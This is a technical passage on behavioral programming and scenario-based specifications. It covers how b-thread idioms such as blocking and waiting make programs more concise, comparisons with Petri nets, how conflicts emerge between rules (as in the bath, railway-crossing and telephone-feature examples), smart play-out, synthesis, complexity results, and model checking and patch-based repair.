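A requirement may be expressible in principle but still need an impractically large program. In *On the Succinctness of Idioms for Concurrent Programming*, Harel, Katz and colleagues (2015) measured a program's size as the total number of states and transitions in its b-threads. They showed that removing any one of the three declarations makes some programs exponentially larger. No finite-state program has to grow by more than that, so removing one declaration does not make any behaviour impossible for these programs.

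Katz and Harel, in *Concurrency Idioms and their Effect on Program Analysis*, illustrate what blocking saves with a program in which every sixth event may be 0 or 1 and all other events are 0. Two b-threads are enough, one cycling through two states and the other through three. Each blocks 1 except in the last state of its cycle. They reach their last states together only at every sixth step, so a 1 can occur only then.

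Using five states instead of six is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly as b-threads are added. Six b-threads with cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 have 41 states in total and allow a 1 only at every 30,030th step. Without blocking, the program's size would need to be about 30,000.

Any b-thread can block an event, so blocking is a concise way to express "and", while requesting is a concise way to express "or". Harel and colleagues illustrate waiting with a program that produces n 0s and then only 1s. Each b-thread counts the 0s in a cycle of its own length and requests 1 when its count reaches the right remainder. A b-thread that has not reached its remainder blocks 1 and requests 0. The b-threads that have reached theirs must wait for that 0 to keep their counts correct. Without waiting, a single b-thread would have to do all the counting.

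B-threads can also need to be much larger than other parallel components because they cannot read each other's internal states. Harel and colleagues compare them with automata in the style of statecharts, a diagram language in which parallel components can test each other's states. Such components can work like the digits of a binary counter and count to n with a size of order (log n)². If no event marks the end of the count, b-threads need a size of at least order n, because they cannot share their progress. However, a programmer can rewrite the inside of one b-thread without checking which others were reading its state. All these examples are artificial, and they show how large the savings can be but not how large they are in ordinary programs.

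### The same behaviour as a Petri net

*What Petri Nets Oblige Us to Say* (Elyasaf, Yaacov and Weiss, 2022) compares b-threads for the railway crossing with Petri nets that other researchers published in 1987 and 2016. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens. An event can occur only if the places leading to it hold enough tokens, and when it occurs it removes those tokens and puts others elsewhere.

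Petri nets and b-threads can express nearly the same things. To translate a net into b-threads, Elyasaf and colleagues give each place a b-thread that counts its tokens and blocks events that need more tokens than the place has. In the other direction, they generate the b-threads' combined state graph and treat it as a net with a single token.

The approaches differ in how much the modeller has to write. Basic Petri nets have no general rule for combining separate requirements, so the modellers built a mechanism by hand, adding extra places and helper events, such as "closing request", that appear in no requirement. As a side effect, the barriers in the 1987 net can go up while a second train is already approaching, then come straight down again. The 2016 version has another helper event to prevent this, but the problem remains in some cases.

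For three tracks, Elyasaf and colleagues generated all sequences of up to 16 events, ignoring the helper events. The two models shared 44.3 million sequences, and the net allowed another 52.6 million that the b-threads did not. When the 2016 modellers added faults to their net, it also excluded sensible sequences. For example, a train that had entered before the barriers came down could not leave while they were still up. On average, the b-threads had about 80 percent fewer states than the nets, and about 66 percent fewer when the helper events were removed from the nets.

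This is decent evidence that a built-in rule for combining requirements prevents mistakes, though the comparison was not neutral. Elyasaf and colleagues extracted the requirements from the older description themselves, and they wrote the b-threads knowing what had gone wrong in the nets. The rule also does not prevent every mistake. When they modelled the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about diners who share forks, everyone could end up waiting forever for a fork in both notations.

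### Context and numbers

The rule "Do not vacuum while someone is asleep" is clear but awkward to write as an ordinary b-thread, because it depends on who is in which room. One workaround is to keep a list of sleepers in a global variable, but this breaks the requirement that b-threads share only events, so the programmer can no longer verify the program. Another is to attach the whole state of the house to every event, which fills the b-threads with repetitive code.

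*Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* adds a shared data store, called the context, and ties each b-thread to a query on that store. The programmer supplies a function that updates the context after each event. Whenever the query has a new answer, the engine starts a new copy of the b-thread for that answer. For the vacuuming rule, the query could be "rooms where someone is asleep". When someone falls asleep in the study, the engine starts a copy that blocks vacuuming there until they wake. In a house with a fixed set of rooms, one ordinary b-thread per room could do the same by tracking events such as "asleep in the study". The extension makes the rule shorter and lets it cover rooms that nobody listed in advance.

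Handling numbers requires a different extension. A drone's next action may combine a speed, a heading and a height, and there are too many combinations to list each as a separate event. Yaacov and colleagues point to versions of behavioral programming in which one event assigns values to several variables, and b-threads use constraints to specify which assignments they request or block. One b-thread might request a speed of at least 5 metres per second, while another blocks any speed above 12 when the drone is below 10 metres. A constraint solver can then choose an event by searching for values that meet the constraints. At a height of 8 metres, it may choose any speed from 5 to 12, because the constraints don't rank the speeds they allow.

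### Preferences, averages and words without events

The solver treats all permitted runs alike because scenarios only divide runs into permitted and forbidden ones, and cannot rank the permitted runs by preference. Someone who would prefer the drone to fly slowly near houses, but would accept a faster flight, has to set a speed limit, which turns the preference into a prohibition. Priorities help a little, because the arbiter can try the slower option first. But they only give an order, so they cannot express that 6 metres per second is slightly better than 7 and much better than 11.

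The same limit applies to trade-offs. Suppose that the owner of a delivery robot would accept a ten-minute delay, but not an hour's, to save a tenth of the battery. The protocol has no way to express how much delay is acceptable for a given saving in battery. The owner can decide each foreseeable case in advance and write the decisions as rules with thresholds, but the program will still have no way to weigh delay against battery in a case that the owner did not foresee.

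B-threads cannot express averages over many runs because they constrain one run at a time. Suppose an assistant should interrupt its user in at most one task out of 20, on average across all users. Three interruptions in one run may be acceptable if such runs are rare but not if they are typical, and we can't tell from that run alone how common they are. Existential charts do refer to the whole set of runs, but they can only require that at least one run follow the chart. A b-thread can count interruptions within a single run and block any that would raise the rate above one in 20. This is stricter than the average, and would stop the assistant from interrupting a user who needed more interruptions during an unusually bad week.

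"Be considerate" fails for the more basic reason that no event corresponds to it. This limit depends on which events the designer has chosen. In a house with a sensor for sleeping people, "do not vacuum while someone is asleep" becomes an ordinary scenario that captures a small part of being considerate. A designer could go further and train a classifier to label each proposed action as considerate or inconsiderate, then add a b-thread that blocks the inconsiderate ones. The b-thread would be a few lines long, and its usefulness would depend almost entirely on the classifier, which is itself a learned system and makes mistakes. Even with perfect labels, the protocol could not weigh one inconvenience against another, as a considerate person does.

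## How do sensible scenarios come into conflict?

A program can fail even when each of its scenarios correctly expresses its own requirement. The failure is an emergent conflict if no scenario shows it when read alone. In *Behavioral Programming*, Harel and colleagues, the founders of the approach, accept that individually valid requirements may clash, and that scenarios written without regard for each other may then behave badly together.

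Blocking a request does not in itself create a conflict. In their tic-tac-toe program, one b-thread keeps requesting all nine squares for the computer while others block the squares that are already marked. Many of these requests can never succeed, which the programmers intended so that the b-thread would not have to keep track of the board. The protocol cannot distinguish such requests from ones that somebody needed. It blocks both, and the engine reports nothing, so a conflict often appears only as an event that fails to happen.

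### Rules that contradict each other

DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, can only start a job or pass. Suppose its owners write two override rules. One forbids starting a job while memory is more than 90 percent full, to protect the jobs that are running. The other forbids passing while a job is waiting, so that the machine does not sit idle. If a job is waiting when memory is 95 percent full, the rules together forbid both actions. The rules may have worked for months before this first happened.

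Harel and colleagues suggest resolving conflicts with priorities or with new b-threads. This works in tic-tac-toe, where a b-thread that enforces turns decides which player moves next. It doesn't help the scheduler, because priorities only choose among permitted events and no b-thread can lift another's block. Someone has to rewrite one of the two rules or give the scheduler another action, such as suspending a running job.

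With that extra action, the two rules are compatible again. But a third rule might forbid suspending any job that has run for more than an hour. When every running job is that old, the scheduler can satisfy any two of the three rules but not all three, so developers who compared the rules two at a time would miss the conflict.

Rules that cover the same decision can also agree. *Behavioral Programming* describes b-threads for a small aircraft with four rotors. When thrust is too low, one b-thread requests more speed from any rotor and blocks slowing any of them down. When the nose is too high, another requests a faster back rotor or a slower front one. Speeding up the back rotor satisfies both. However, the printed description has the second b-thread also block the two changes it requests, when it was evidently meant to block their opposites. A program that followed this wording could never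 bring the nose down. This contradiction is within a single scenario and does not emerge from combining several.

### Dead ends reached by permitted steps

Some rules are compatible in principle but fail if events occur in the wrong order. An example is the program that pours three measures of hot water and three of cold, when the only added rule forbids two HOTs in a row. Yaacov and colleagues introduce this rule to address a safety concern that arises after the system has been running for a while.

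```python
@thread
def no_two_hot():
    while True:
        yield sync(waitFor=HOT)
        yield sync(waitFor=All(), block=HOT)
```

After each HOT, the b-thread blocks HOT until some other event occurs. The program stops when all six measures are in the bath or when the rule blocks every remaining request.

The COLDs leave four places for a HOT: before the first, second and third COLD, and after the third. The rule allows at most one HOT in each place. At each of the first three places, the arbiter can either pour a HOT or go straight to the next COLD. These three choices give 2³ = 8 runs. After the third COLD, the arbiter has no choice but to pour one more HOT if any remains, and then the program stops.

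| HOT before 1st COLD? | Before 2nd? | Before 3rd? | Complete run | HOTs missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | HCHCHC | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | HCHCCH | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | HCCHCH | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | CHCHCH | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | HCCCH | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | CHCCH | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | CCHCH | 1 |
| No | No | No | CCCH | 2 |

If the arbiter chooses uniformly among the permitted events, each of the three choices has probability ½ and every other step is forced. Each run therefore has probability

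½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

and the program halts with hot water missing with probability 4 × 1/8 = ½.

The probability that the program finishes depends on how many COLDs are available to separate the HOTs. With n measures of each, the program finishes only if the arbiter uses at least n − 1 of the first n places, which has probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ. For ten measures of each, this is 11/1024, or about 1 percent. With three HOTs and ten COLDs, the program fails only if the arbiter uses at most one of the first ten places, so the probability of failure is 11/1024. The rarer failure may be worse in practice, because a short test will probably miss it.

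Failure can also become inevitable well before the program stops. In CCCH, this happens after the second COLD, because only two places remain for three HOTs. The next two steps are still permitted, and the arbiter takes them. Harel and colleagues describe the same weakness in naive play-out.

An arbiter that ranks the b-threads removes randomness, but whether the program works then depends on the ranking. Every run is HCHCHC if the hot tap ranks first and CCCH if the cold tap does. A learned agent that chose between the taps could have the same effect through a tendency it picked up in training.

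Yaacov and colleagues give another example, in which a machine makes batter for blueberry pancakes from dry and wet mixtures. To keep the berries from bursting, two b-threads block adding them until 75 percent of the mixture is in and the batter is fairly thin. When the dry and wet portions are added in certain orders, the batter is never thin enough at the right time, and the pancakes come out without blueberries. The machine still mixes all the batter, so a test that checked only whether the batter was mixed would pass.

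### A requirement postponed for ever

The railway crossing has the same structure as the bath. Freight trains correspond to HOT, maintenance trains to COLD, and the later rule that a maintenance train must come between two freight trains corresponds to `no_two_hot`. Freight and maintenance trains can therefore arrive in eight orders, four of which leave out at least the third freight train. The program still appears to work because passenger trains keep running.

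Yaacov and colleagues trace the fault to an older b-thread, not to the new rule. The railway required freight trains to approach at least three times, but the b-thread only requested three approaches, which does not guarantee that they happen. The new rule exposed this mistake. A maintainer who blamed the new rule and removed it would still have a program that breaks the requirement.

A model checker found such a violation that does not depend on the new rule. One freight train approaches and the barriers go down. Passenger trains then approach, enter and leave forever, while the freight train never enters. Another b-thread keeps the barriers down while any train is in the crossing zone, so the road also stays closed forever. In this run the freight train's next step is always permitted, and the arbiter never picks it. An arbiter that chose at random would eventually pick it with probability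 1. But once the maintenance trains have run out while two freight trains are still due, no arbiter can help.

Yaacov and colleagues then tried to repair the program by adding b-threads, as earlier work on behavioral programming had recommended. Their first repair required another kind of train between any two passenger trains during the first six rounds. This stopped passenger trains from crowding out the others at the start, but it created a deadlock. Suppose three maintenance trains arrive, then a freight train, then a passenger train. The original rule blocks the next freight train until a maintenance train comes, and the repair blocks the next passenger train until some other train comes. No maintenance trains are left, so the crossing halts.

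The second repair divides the first nine approaches into three rounds. Each kind of train must approach exactly once in each round, and after the third round passenger trains may run freely. This removed every violation and still allows all four good orders of freight and maintenance trains, but it also forbids harmless behaviour. The day can no longer begin with two passenger trains, although the railway had said that passenger trains may approach at any time.

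Such a restriction can also cause the next conflict. If the railway later bans passenger trains until all the freight and maintenance trains are through, the crossing halts after two trains, because the repaired program cannot finish its first round without a passenger train. The original requirements allow such a ban. Yaacov and colleagues concluded that stating the missing requirement directly, with the must-finish mark, was better than patching each bad run.

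### A violation the environment can force

The arbiter in the bath program chooses every event, so a good enough arbiter could avoid the dead ends. When the environment chooses some of the events, it may be able to break a requirement no matter how the system acts. A specification is called realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever its environment does.

One example is a game that Yaacov and colleagues program in another part of their work. The game starts with a circle of empty buckets. In each turn, Cinderella's stepmother distributes a fixed amount of water among the buckets as she likes, and Cinderella then empties a fixed number of adjacent buckets. Cinderella must keep any bucket from filling up.

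Four buckets hold three units each. Each turn, the stepmother pours in two units and Cinderella empties two adjacent buckets. The stepmother first pours one unit into each of two opposite buckets. Cinderella can empty only one of them, and the stepmother then pours her next two units into the other, which fills it. Cinderella has no strategy that prevents this, so the requirement is not realizable.

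If each bucket holds four units, Cinderella can keep playing forever. Suppose that at most one unit is left when a turn begins, as is true at the start. After the stepmother pours, the buckets contain at most three units in total. The four buckets form two pairs of neighbors, and one pair holds at most one unit, so Cinderella empties the other. At most one unit is left again, and no bucket has ever held more than three. Whether the requirement is realizable therefore depends on a single unit of capacity, which is not apparent from reading the rules one by one.

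The program by Yaacov and colleagues has a b-thread that blocks any event that would put more water in a bucket than it can hold. This works because the moves of the stepmother, who pours the water, are also requests, and the engine chooses among them. A real opponent could ignore the block. Likewise, if a delivery robot has a rule against being within two metres of a person, anyone can break the rule by walking up to the robot. A simulation in which the engine also chooses the environment's moves can therefore hide such conflicts.

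### Behaviour that no scenario describes

Scenarios that are each correct can combine in a new way to produce unwanted behaviour. *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, by Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, gives an example from a nuclear plant, where the daily amounts of uranium fuel and nitric acid must be equal to avoid an accident. One client program sends both stores a message to add one unit, and another sends both a message to double the amount.

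The designers draw two charts, one in which both stores add one unit and then double, and another in which both double and then add one unit. If each store starts at 10, the first chart ends with 22 units of each material and the second with 21. But the uranium store may receive the addition first while the acid store receives the doubling first, which leaves 22 units of uranium and 21 of acid. Both clients have followed their parts in the charts, and each store has received a sequence that appears in one of them.

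Alur and colleagues call such a run an implied scenario. Any set of components that can carry out both charts can also carry out this run, because no component observes the whole system. One chart alone does not necessarily imply the run, because the clients could then follow an order fixed in advance.

*Detecting Implied Scenarios in MSCs Using LTSA* (Uchitel, Kramer and Magee, 2001) uses a steam boiler as its example. A control unit switches a pressure sensor on and off. The sensor sends its readings to a database, which the control unit queries before it sends a command to an actuator. The message sequence charts require a new reading each time the sensor is switched on, before the control unit queries the database. Yet the system can follow this sequence: sensor on, reading stored, sensor off, sensor on, query. The control unit then acts on pressure data from before the sensor was restarted.

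The control unit cannot detect when a reading arrives, and the database cannot detect when the sensor is switched on or off, so neither has the information needed to hold back the query. Uchitel and colleagues proved that every implementation with these components and messages allows the bad sequence, so better programming inside the components cannot remove it. The design itself has to change, for example by having the control unit send the database a message at each restart. Uchitel and colleagues also point out that an implied scenario may be acceptable behaviour that nobody thought to draw.

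A behavioral program with one arbiter avoids this particular cause of conflict. A b-thread can observe all three events, so it could wait for the sensor to be switched on and then block queries until the next reading. The problem returns when developers divide b-threads into groups that do not wait for each other. It can also arise among several learned agents if each has its own engine and observes only part of what the others do.

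### Conflicts in larger systems

Telephone companies met these problems on a large scale long before anyone attached scenarios to learned agents. A feature is an addition to the basic telephone service, such as call forwarding. Different developers usually add features at different times and develop and test them in isolation (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003). The resulting problem is called feature interaction. *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems* (Keck and Kuehn, 1998) describes it as a combination of services that behaves differently from what the individual services would suggest.

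In a standard example, parents block a number on the family telephone. Their teenager sets the telephone to forward its calls to that number, then calls the home number from the same line. If the exchange checks only the number dialled, the call goes through. A b-thread that blocked the event "dial this number" would also let the call through, but one that blocked "connect this line to this number" would stop it, whichever feature requested the connection.

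But the stricter block may also stop calls that the parents never meant to forbid. Suppose the family rings a friend who has forwarded all calls to the forbidden number for the afternoon. The block now cuts off that call. Whether that counts as a fault depends on why the parents blocked the number. The *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* says that the boundary between good and bad interactions is often subjective, and that some interactions are helpful. A tool can find a case where two features interact, but somebody still has to decide what should happen in it.

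Features can also conflict by handling the same situation in different ways. When a line is busy, one feature may retry the call later while another forwards it to someone else. If the features are written as b-threads, each requests its own response. A request stays in force until the arbiter grants it or the b-thread moves on, so the system might forward the call and then ring the original number again. No rule forbids this and nothing gets stuck, but the responses were meant as alternatives, and neither b-thread specifies that.

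The best account of experience with live sequence charts is *Some Methodological Observations Resulting from Experience Using LSCs*, by Harel, Kugler and Weiss. They used the Play-Engine with industrial partners on four systems: sensor checks for an unmanned aircraft, a reconnaissance system for the F-16, a telephone service that finds a nearby doctor or mechanic, and a machine that personalises smart cards. They were surprised to find naive play-out very useful for many models, although in others it got stuck. This fits the bath calculation, since an arbiter that never looks ahead does well when there is plenty of slack and badly when there is little. However, they do not report how many conflicts occurred, and they were assessing a method that Harel had helped to invent.

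They recommend starting with small charts because these make the basic behaviour easier to understand. But many small charts can interleave in numerous ways, which makes the set harder to analyse. In the smart-card project, each station on the production line had its own scenarios. Merging many of these scenarios into one large chart made checking the machine's properties several orders of magnitude faster. The team kept both versions and used whichever suited the question.

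Harel and colleagues also found that a generic chart, which applies to every object of a certain type, is harder to change than a chart about one particular object, because whoever edits it has to consider every object it might apply to. They therefore advise testing concrete charts first and making them generic once they are stable. The same caution would apply to a rule for learned agents that begins "in any room" or "for every user".

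### Does a new scenario leave the others unaffected?

Advocates of behavioral programming often present independence as its main advantage. Harel, Marron and Weiss illustrate this with tic-tac-toe tactics. Yaacov and colleagues introduce the maintenance-train rule as a b-thread that developers can add or remove "without affecting the other b-threads". In the same passage they say the rule changes the system's behaviour, and a few lines later they describe the stranded freight trains.

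The claim is true of the program's text but not of its behaviour. Nobody has to edit `hot_tap` when adding `no_two_hot`, which is useful because the old code still corresponds line by line to the old requirement. But in the run CCCH, `hot_tap` contains the same three requests as before and never gets past the second.

Removing or reducing a scenario can also cause a conflict. If the railway deletes the b-thread that requests maintenance trains but keeps the rule about them, only one freight train can ever arrive. If someone reduces `cold_tap` to one measure, there is room for only two HOTs, and the bath lacks hot water in every run, even though the hot tap and the rule that restricts it haven't changed.

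The type of b-thread a developer adds limits what can go wrong. As long as b-threads share only events, adding one that only blocks events preserves existing safety properties, while adding one that only requests events keeps every existing run possible. So a developer who adds a prohibition should check whether the system can still finish its work, and one who adds a request should check whether any new event sequence is dangerous. Both checks involve the whole program, even when the change is a single new file.

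## Can conflicts be found and resolved automatically?

When several people keep adding rules to a program, checking all of it by hand after each change soon becomes impractical. Tools can do much of this work. Some work while the program runs, looking for a safe way to continue. Others search for failures before it runs, and a few add rules to prevent them.

### Smart play-out

Naive play-out picks its events one at a time, so a super-step (its reaction to one user action) can get stuck before every active chart is complete. Smart play-out, which Harel and colleagues presented in 2002, plans the whole super-step with a model checker. A model checker normally tests a claim about a system and, if the claim is false, produces a run that refutes it. Smart play-out deliberately gives it a claim that ought to be false:

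1. The tool selects the charts that could become active during this super-step.
2. It encodes them as a transition system. One variable per chart records whether the chart is active, and others record how far each object has moved down its line.
3. It allows a message only if at least one active chart contains it and every active chart that contains it is ready for it.
4. It sets the variables to their values just after the user's action.
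5. It asks the model checker to prove that some chart will always remain active.

For charts 1 to t, the claim in step 5 is

G(active₁ ∨ active₂ ∨ … ∨ activeₜ)

A run that refutes this claim reaches a point where no chart is active. Step 3 has excluded violations, so every chart that was active must have finished properly. The run is therefore a legal super-step, and the engine performs it.

If the model checker proves the claim, no legal super-step exists. Harel and colleagues give the example of two charts that both apply when the user opens a phone's cover. One requires the display to show the time before its background turns green, and the other requires the opposite order. For a phone with about 35 charts and 40 types of message, finding a super-step took less than a second on a standard PC.

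Planning also helps with deadlines. Harel, Kugler and Pnueli, in *Smart Play-Out Extended*, describe a phone that must show its reception level more than 2 time units after its cover opens, and then open its antenna more than 8 units after the cover opens. Another chart requires the antenna to open less than 2 units after the reception level appears. Naive play-out shows the reception level as soon as it can, so it cannot open the antenna in time. Smart play-out waits until 8 units have passed and then does both together.

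A legal super-step may still be unwanted. A chart imposes no duties until its prechart is complete, so the system can avoid a duty by interrupting the prechart. Harel and colleagues noticed that the model checker's search often led to runs of this kind, which obey every chart but leave out specified behaviour.

### Problems beyond the next super-step

Smart play-out looks one super-step ahead and cannot undo earlier ones. Harel, Kantor and Maoz, in *On the Power of Play-Out for Scenario-Based Programs*, construct charts that exploit this limit. In the simplest case, the user has two buttons, 1 and 2, and the system can perform events a to e.

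| When this has happened | The system must perform |
|---|---|
| 1 | a |
| 1 | b |
| a, then b, then 2 | c, then d, then e |
| c | e, then d |

After the user presses 1, smart play-out may choose to perform a and b in either order, because both orders complete the active charts. If it chooses a before b and the user then presses 2, the system has to perform c. After that, one chart forbids e before d and another forbids d before e, so the system is stuck. If the system always performs b before a, the trigger for c, d and e is never complete, and the system can continue forever whatever the user presses.

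No fixed amount of lookahead is enough for every set of charts. For any number k, Harel and colleagues construct a similar set that defeats an engine looking k super-steps ahead. They also prove that each set of charts has some sufficient depth, and they show how to calculate one. But this calculated depth is greater than the number of configurations the charts can reach, so it is of little practical use for a large system.

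### A game against the environment

A complete analysis treats the charts as a game. The environment makes a move, such as pressing a button, and the system replies with a super-step. The system loses if it has no legal reply. A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing replies that works whatever moves the environment makes. One winning strategy for the four charts is to perform b before a each time 1 is pressed. Synthesis computes such a strategy automatically and uses it as the program.

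If the system has no winning strategy, the environment has one. In the bucket game, for example, the stepmother wins by pouring water into two opposite buckets. For a larger specification, the environment's strategy may have too many branches for a person to read. *Counter Play-Out* (Maoz and Saar, 2013) turns such a strategy into an interactive debugging session, in which the tool makes the environment's moves and the engineer chooses the system's replies. The engineer is certain to lose eventually, and the moves that lead to the loss help explain the conflict.

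If someone adds a fifth chart to the example, requiring a to come before b after each press of 1, the specification becomes unrealizable. In a counter play-out session, the tool would press 1 and the engineer would have to reply with a and then b. The tool would then press 2. The engineer would perform c and find that every possible next event violates some chart, because the charts contradict each other about d and e.

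Maoz and Saar compute the environment's strategy by solving a Rabin game, a kind of infinite game in which the winner depends on which states keep recurring. They built the method into PlayGo, a development environment for scenario-based programs. The strategy proves that the specification has a conflict, but several changes might remove it. In the example, the engineer could delete the new chart or change the order in either of the charts that mention d and e.

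### How hard the questions are

Harel and colleagues survey the computational complexity of these tasks, meaning how the worst-case work grows with input size. Most of the results come from Bontemps and Pierre-Yves Schobbens.

| Question | Complexity | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does a self-contained program with a single component satisfy the charts? | coNP-complete | A bad run is easy to confirm, but all known methods may need exponential time to rule out every bad run |
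| Does a program satisfy them if it has an outside environment or several components? | PSPACE-complete | The memory needed grows moderately, but all known methods may need exponential time |
| Can any run follow a given existential chart without breaking the universal ones? | PSPACE-complete | The same applies, even if the environment cooperates |
| Does a legal super-step exist now? | PSPACE-complete | Smart play-out may face a search this hard after every user action |
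| Can one central controller satisfy the charts against every environment? | EXPTIME-complete | Some specifications require exponential time, whatever the method |
| Can separate controllers, one for each object, satisfy them? | Undecidable | No algorithm can answer correctly in every case |

These are worst cases, and the phone with 35 charts was evidently much easier. But Bontemps found that all these problems remain hard even for charts without loops, conditions or alternative branches. Checking a self-contained program and deciding whether one central controller can exist are both easier for charts than for linear temporal logic, because charts have limited expressive power.

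Synthesis can also produce a very large program. Bontemps and Schobbens constructed charts of size n for which any controller needs memory of size at least 2^(c·n log n), for some constant c. These charts allow events in many different orders, and the controller has to remember which order occurred.

The undecidable case matters for teams of agents that each have their own engine. Bontemps offers a method for separate controllers that may fail to find a solution even when one exists. Putting all the rules under one arbiter makes the question decidable again, but every agent then has to synchronise with it.

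### Checking a behavioral program in advance

Model checkers can also examine b-threads before anyone uses the program. An explicit model checker visits the program's combined states one by one, and their number can multiply with each added b-thread. Yaacov and colleagues tested a symbolic alternative in their 2025 evaluation of the BPpy library. Their tool explores each b-thread separately and translates it into a module for an existing model checker. That checker represents large sets of combined states with binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical conditions, so it doesn't have to list each state.

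Yaacov and colleagues compared this tool with the explicit checker in BPjs, the JavaScript framework. None of the test programs violated its specification, so both checkers had to cover the whole state space. The bath programs below have one b-thread for hot water and three for cold.

| Program | Events | States | Symbolic checker | Explicit checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, 30 portions | 4 | 11,437 | 3.9 seconds | 398.8 seconds |
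| Bath, 90 portions | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 seconds | Timed out |
| Six dining philosophers | 36 | 30,862 | Timed out | 56.8 seconds |
| Nine dining philosophers | 54 | 3,299,501 | Timed out | Ran out of memory |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | Timed out | 1,852.1 seconds |

With a time limit of 60 minutes, the symbolic checker covered the bath program's half a million states in 7.4 seconds but failed on the philosophers program's 30,862 states. Yaacov and colleagues attribute this to the number of events, which was four for the bath and 36 for the philosophers. An agent with dozens of possible actions may therefore also be hard to check symbolically, even if its override rules have few states.

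Both tools can also limit the check to a fixed number of steps. With such a limit, a different symbolic method checked the nine philosophers in 11.2 seconds and tic-tac-toe in 26.1 seconds. A fixed limit can cover an entire game of tic-tac-toe, but a scheduler may run for months, and the check will miss any conflict that first arises after the limit.

Sometimes developers need to know how often a failure will happen. BPpy lets a b-thread make choices with stated probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the exact chance of an outcome. This works well for small programs, but on a ten-door version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens losing doors before the contestant makes a final choice, the analysis exceeded its two-hour limit once the host opened five doors. For larger systems, developers may only be able to estimate the chance by running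 the program many times.

Developers can also sample permitted runs to find failures in the software that the scenarios describe. Weiss and colleagues did this with Magento, a platform for online shops. One shipping fee fault depended on how actions from different sessions overlapped, and it appeared in only 3.6 percent of unguided replays. Giving priority to runs with more of the relevant overlap raised this to 41.2 percent. This makes a known fault much easier to study, but sampling cannot prove that a program has no other faults.

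### Repair by adding blocks

A model checker's counterexamples can also be used to repair the program. Harel, Katz and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Intrusive Repair of Safety and Liveness Violations in Reactive Programs*, turn them into b-threads automatically. After someone adds a new requirement, the tool searches for runs that violate it. For each bad run, it adds a b-thread, called a patch, that waits for the same sequence of events and then blocks the last event that the program itself requested. The arbiter must then choose another request, if there is one.

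The bath program with three measures of each temperature shows why a repair sometimes has to act earlier. When the rule against two HOTs in a row is in force, the run COLD, COLD, COLD, HOT ends with two measures of hot water missing. Blocking its final HOT would be useless, because the program has no other request at that point. A patch has to act before the good runs become impossible. Three copies of this b-thread are enough:

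```python
@thread
def patch(history):
    for expected in history:
        if (yield sync(waitFor=All())) != expected:
            return
    yield sync(waitFor=All(), block=COLD)

patches = [patch([COLD]),
           patch([COLD, HOT, COLD]),
           patch([HOT, COLD, COLD])]
```

Each copy follows the run from the start and stops if the run departs from the copy's history. If the whole history occurs, the copy blocks COLD for one round, so the arbiter has to pour HOT. Together the patches remove the four failing runs and keep the four successful ones.

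For a liveness property, Harel and colleagues use a less restrictive patch. When the program is in a loop where the required event never happens, the patch blocks the loop's next event with a small probability. This eventually gives other requests a chance without permanently forbidding the loop's events. At the railway crossing, for instance, such a patch could occasionally hold back a passenger train so that a waiting freight train could enter.

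The patches are short and work with any arbiter, including one that a developer installs later. But finding all the bad runs requires a full model check, which may be impossible for a large program, so Harel and colleagues also propose a limited version that examines only the neighbourhood of one reported failure.

The bath patches are also hard to maintain, which is a more serious weakness. They list particular histories but leave out the general rule that the cold water must last long enough to separate the hot. If someone changes three measures to four, the patches will no longer prevent every failure, and a reader won't be able to tell why from their code. Yaacov and colleagues add that it is hard to work out the general pattern behind individual bad runs.

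### Arbiters that search

If the program states the missing requirement with the must-finish mark instead, the arbiter has to satisfy it. Yaacov and colleagues give two ways to build such an arbiter. One translates the program into a generalised Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run keeps returning to each of several sets of states. There is one set for each b-thread i:

Fᵢ = {s : Lᵢ(s) = 0}

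Each set Fᵢ contains the program states in which b-thread i is not at a marked point. A run that visits every Fᵢ infinitely often is live, because no b-thread stays at its marked points forever.

The arbiter looks for groups of states that can all reach one another and that include a state from every Fᵢ. A run can cycle through such a group forever and remain live. The arbiter then finds all the states that can lead to one of these groups and never selects an event that would take the run outside those states. In the bath program, if `hot_tap` marks its requests as must-finish, this rules out the same three COLDs as the patches. If the number of measures changes, the tool can recalculate the forbidden choices without new b-threads.

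The other method treats the program as a Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning. For a single b-thread with a must-finish mark L, Yaacov and colleagues define the reward for moving from state s to s′ by event e as

| Condition | R(s, e, s′) |
|---|---|
| L(s) = 0 and L(s′) = 1 | −1 |
| L(s) = 1 and L(s′) = 0 | +1 |
| Otherwise | 0 |

Entering marked states therefore costs one point, and leaving them earns it back. Q\*(s, e) denotes the highest discounted return the program can obtain by choosing e in state s. At time t, the arbiter may choose an event e only if

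R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₜ₋₁ + Q\*(sₜ, e) > −1

where R₀ to Rₜ₋₁ are the rewards so far, without discounting. If the program starts in an unmarked state, these past rewards add up to 0 whenever it is in an unmarked state and to −1 whenever it is in a marked one.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, an initial event has put `hot_tap` into its marked state, and the arbiter has just poured one COLD. If it now pours HOT, the third HOT can come four events later at the earliest, so Q\* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The total is about −0.34, and the arbiter may choose HOT. If it pours another COLD, `hot_tap` can never finish, so Q\* is 0, the total is exactly −1, and the arbiter must not choose COLD.

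Yaacov and colleagues prove that every live run passes this test at each step. They also prove that if the arbiter chooses at random among the events that pass, an infinite run that passes at each step is live with probability 1. The main idea is that, in a marked state, an event passes only if it begins a path to an unmarked state. If the arbiter keeps choosing at random, it will eventually follow such a path.

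The theorem does not guarantee that the arbiter will always have another event to choose. Suppose the program is in an unmarked state, and one available event leads to another unmarked state whose only continuation enters marked states for ever. That continuation has a value of −1, so with a discount rate of 0.9 the event before it has a value of −0.9 and passes the test. At the next step, no event passes and the program stops, even if a different choice would have kept it live. Yaacov and colleagues take such a stop as evidence that the requirements conflict, but in this case the requirements are compatible. The automaton method avoids this problem by excluding every state from which no live run is possible.

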